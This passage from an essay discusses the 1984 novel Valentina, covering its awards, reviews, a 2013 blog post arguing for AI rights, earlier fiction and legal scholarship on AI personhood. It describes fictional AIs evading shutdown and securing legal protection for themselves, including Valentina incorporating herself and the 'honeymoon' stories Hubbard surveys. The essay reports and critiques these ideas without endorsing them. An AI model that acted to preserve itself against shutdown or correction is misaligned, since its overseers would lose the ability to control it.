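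"Press Enter" won the Nebula and Locus awards too, and Author Wars' *Press Enter ▮* record lists reprints in three best-of-the-year anthologies and several collections of prize winners. According to the book database Worlds Without End, the novella "Valentina" has no known publication outside *Analog* except as part of the novel. After 1985, readers needed a back issue or the Baen paperback. There was apparently also a German edition, since Author Wars' *Joseph H. Delaney* bibliography lists *Valentina Computerfrau* ("Valentina, computer woman").

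The novel came sixth in the first-novel category of the poll run by *Locus*, the science fiction trade magazine. Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Wild Shore* won and William Gibson's *Neuromancer* came second. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1985* lists eleven books below *Valentina*, including first novels by Charles de Lint and Melissa Scott.

### What reviewers thought

After Don D'Ammassa's early notice, Patrick McGuire reviewed the book in the January 1985 *Fantasy Review*, Tom Easton in the February *Analog*, and Robert Coulson in the July *Amazing Stories*, according to Author Wars. The listings don't include the reviewers' opinions, so the easiest verdicts to find come from an encyclopedia and a few online readers.

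In the SF Encyclopedia, Clute writes that the novel tells its story "rather more grippingly" than *In the Face of My Enemy*, Delaney's space opera about an immortal shape-changer. On Goodreads, the novel averages about 3.6 out of 5 from 42 ratings, more than half of which are four or five stars.

Printable Tire's 2012 review is the most detailed and most divided. The reviewer calls the book "an intelligent, realistic portrayal of computer sentience" and recommends it to people interested in cybernetics or corporate law, but adds that it is "just not a very good novel". Printable Tire found the plot lacklustre and the characters uninteresting, with Valentina only barely better than the rest. The reviewer also credits Delaney and Stiegler with raising concerns that had become more relevant since 1984, such as corporations having the same rights as people. The US Supreme Court had decided *Citizens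 United*, its landmark case on corporate campaign spending, in 2010.

Readers disagree about the characters. Rout thinks Valentina has a personality, which AIs in fiction often lack. A reader in 2022 loved the characters but did not understand the computer sequences. ppint calls the two human helpers cardboard but gives the book eight out of ten and still rereads it.

Weak characters damage this novel more than they would most thrillers, because readers have to believe that Valentina is a person. If they don't get to know her, they have to take that on trust. Printable Tire's complaint about the time spent with her enemies is therefore serious, since the pages about the lawyer and his wizards could have been used to show that she has a self.

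### A blog post that uses the novel as an argument

The 2013 post *All Volitional Beings Deserve Rights* makes the most direct use of the novel in an argument about AI rights. It opens with a prediction that a robot, computer or program will eventually be sentient enough to sue for its rights, and the blogger takes this to be the point of *Valentina*.

The blogger thinks the practical obstacles are mostly gone. Besides filing its papers electronically, a program could now attend its own hearing as an avatar. Courts already let prisoners appear by closed-circuit television, a practice that criminologists concerned with prisoners' rights had opposed for almost twenty years.

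The blogger takes the basis of rights from a 1966 lecture by Nathaniel Branden, then a close associate of the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand. Branden imagined a Martian that perceives infrared through sensors on its cheeks instead of seeing with eyes. He said such differences don't matter because the ability to reason is what distinguishes human beings. The blogger concludes that we judge who or what has rights "by that standard alone".

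Branden changes only the Martian's sense organs, so it is still alive and presumably still has wishes and can suffer. The example shows that eyes are unimportant, but not that reason is enough for rights. A better test would be something that only reasons, such as a program that works out tax deductions, and hardly anyone would give that rights. Reason doesn't seem necessary either, since newborn babies can't reason and nobody thinks they have no rights.

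The blogger doesn't apply the standard consistently. Near the end of the post, the essential characteristic becomes "evidence of self-awareness", and the title refers to volition, the ability to choose. Valentina meets any of these standards because she reasons, knows that she exists and makes choices, but a program with only one of these abilities would qualify under some standards and not others.

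The post then acknowledges that asserting rights is useless unless a government enforces them, and suggests that programs could look for a sympathetic country. It notes that small nations were among the early providers of Internet domain names to people whose own governments were too restrictive. Something similar happened later, in 2017, when Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Gellers (2021) collects some of the reactions, including Bryson's ("obviously bullshit"), in *Rights for Robots*.

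Unlike a domain name, legal personhood may not work everywhere. A program that is a person in one country could be property in another, and Valentina's memory is spread across the world. A corporation would have less of this problem, because courts generally let foreign companies sue.

The blogger's last question is where a program like this "resides" if it can reach nearly two billion personal computers, about a million mainframes, six billion mobile phones, and the computers in cars and the spacecraft around Mars. The blogger doesn't answer it, but courts need an answer, since whether they can hear a case often depends on where the parties live. The blogger also overlooks an advantage of incorporation. A company is legally at home in the state where it incorporated, so Valentina's company would have a legal address even though she doesn't.

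### Did the idea start with *Valentina*?

Rout calls the novel the source of the idea that an AI would incorporate itself, implying that the idea was new and that later writers took it from the book.

Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) comes close to disproving the claim that the novel's idea was new. Andrew, a household robot, earns money from his woodcarving, and a lawyer suggests setting up a trust to manage it and give him some protection from a hostile world. Later Andrew asks a court for his freedom. As Hubbard recounts, the judge grants it because nobody may deny freedom to an object with "a mind advanced enough to grasp the concept and desire the state". The story therefore used a legal device to protect a machine, and then freed the machine, eight years before *Valentina*, although the trust was a human's idea and protected Andrew's money rather than Andrew himself.

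Mike, the computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), uses a simpler method than Valentina, who creates a corporate person. He passes himself off as a natural person, Adam Selene, who leads a revolution and appears only as a voice or on a video screen.

*Neuromancer* appeared in July 1984, after the *Valentina* novella and before the novel. One of its AIs, Wintermute, has limited Swiss citizenship, though a family company owns its software and mainframe. Another character finds this ridiculous, like owning somebody's brain while the thoughts in it are Swiss. As in *Valentina*, a mind with its own legal status runs on a machine that others own, but Wintermute does not found a company as Valentina does.

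None of these three stories has an AI form a corporation for its own protection, so Rout may be right about that narrower idea. Confirming it would take a long search through old magazines. The broader idea, that a machine could use existing legal forms to protect its interests, is certainly older than the novel.

Rout gives no evidence that later writers took the idea from *Valentina*. Bayern's proposal for companies without human members depends on the wording of modern LLC laws, and a law professor could arrive at it from those laws alone. Freitas had a better opportunity to come across Valentina, since *Analog* published his article "Xenopsychology" the month before her first story appeared in the May issue, which he may well have seen. But he could have thought of robots' legal problems on his own.

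### Scholars and the novel

The academic literature on AI rights seems to have largely passed the book by.

In 1988, McNally and Inayatullah, two planners working for Hawaii's courts, published *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*, an essay on the rights of robots. They predicted that robots would probably have rights within 25 to 50 years, and they expected science fiction writers to help build the case by arguing that robots are "a legitimate category of life". None of their 62 notes cites *Valentina*. The fiction they do cite is an Asimov novel, for the laws of robotics, and a short play about industrial robots.

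Some of their questions could have come from the novel, such as whether robots might claim protection against searches of their memory banks, or against having their power cut off as a cruel punishment. But they credit most of their legal analysis to a 1981 article by Sam Lehman-Wilzig, which compared intelligent machines to dangerous products, dangerous animals, slaves, people with diminished capacity, children and agents. They don't discuss incorporation as an option. They probably would have if they had read *Valentina*, so the resemblance looks like a coincidence.

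McNally and Inayatullah also use a test from the law professor Christopher Stone, who argued in the 1970s that natural objects such as trees and rivers should have legal rights. For Stone, a thing holds rights only if it can bring a lawsuit itself, the court considers injury to it, and any remedy benefits it. Valentina fails this test, though her corporation passes.

Two law articles from the 1990s are more likely to cite the novel. In *Legal personhood for artificial intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum asks whether an AI could become a legal person, but treats the question as theoretical because no program of the time had the abilities to make a court take it seriously. Curtis Karnow wrote in 1994 about rights for electronic personalities. Neither article is known to cite the novel, but a passing mention could easily go unnoticed in the long footnotes of a law review article.

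*Valentina*'s absence is most surprising in the survey of science fiction that closes Hubbard's 2011 article. The survey covers dozens of works in about eighteen pages. Hubbard describes a group of "honeymoon" stories, including *When HARLIE Was One* and *The Adolescence of P-1*, in which some humans protect a newly self-aware AI from others who want to shut it down. *Valentina* has this plot. Hubbard complains that such stories stop once the AI is safe, so readers never learn whether people in general come to accept it. *Valentina* would have been useful to him here, because Valentina's corporation is at least an arrangement that could continue after the fighting ended. But Hubbard warns that science fiction is too vast for more than a brief, illustrative discussion, so the omission needn't mean he thought little of the book.

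Gellers also opens his introduction with fiction, in his case dialogue from *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an operating system. He then uses Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, Frankenstein's monster and the android Data from *Star Trek* to explain what robots and androids are. All of these are far better known than *Valentina*, which makes them more useful for introducing the subject to new readers.

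The novel's obscurity is probably the main reason AI rights researchers have paid it little attention, but their limited awareness of related work may have contributed. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, found that researchers in the field often seemed unaware of colleagues working on overlapping questions. Researchers who missed each other's articles were unlikely to find a 1984 paperback unless they happened to read science fiction.
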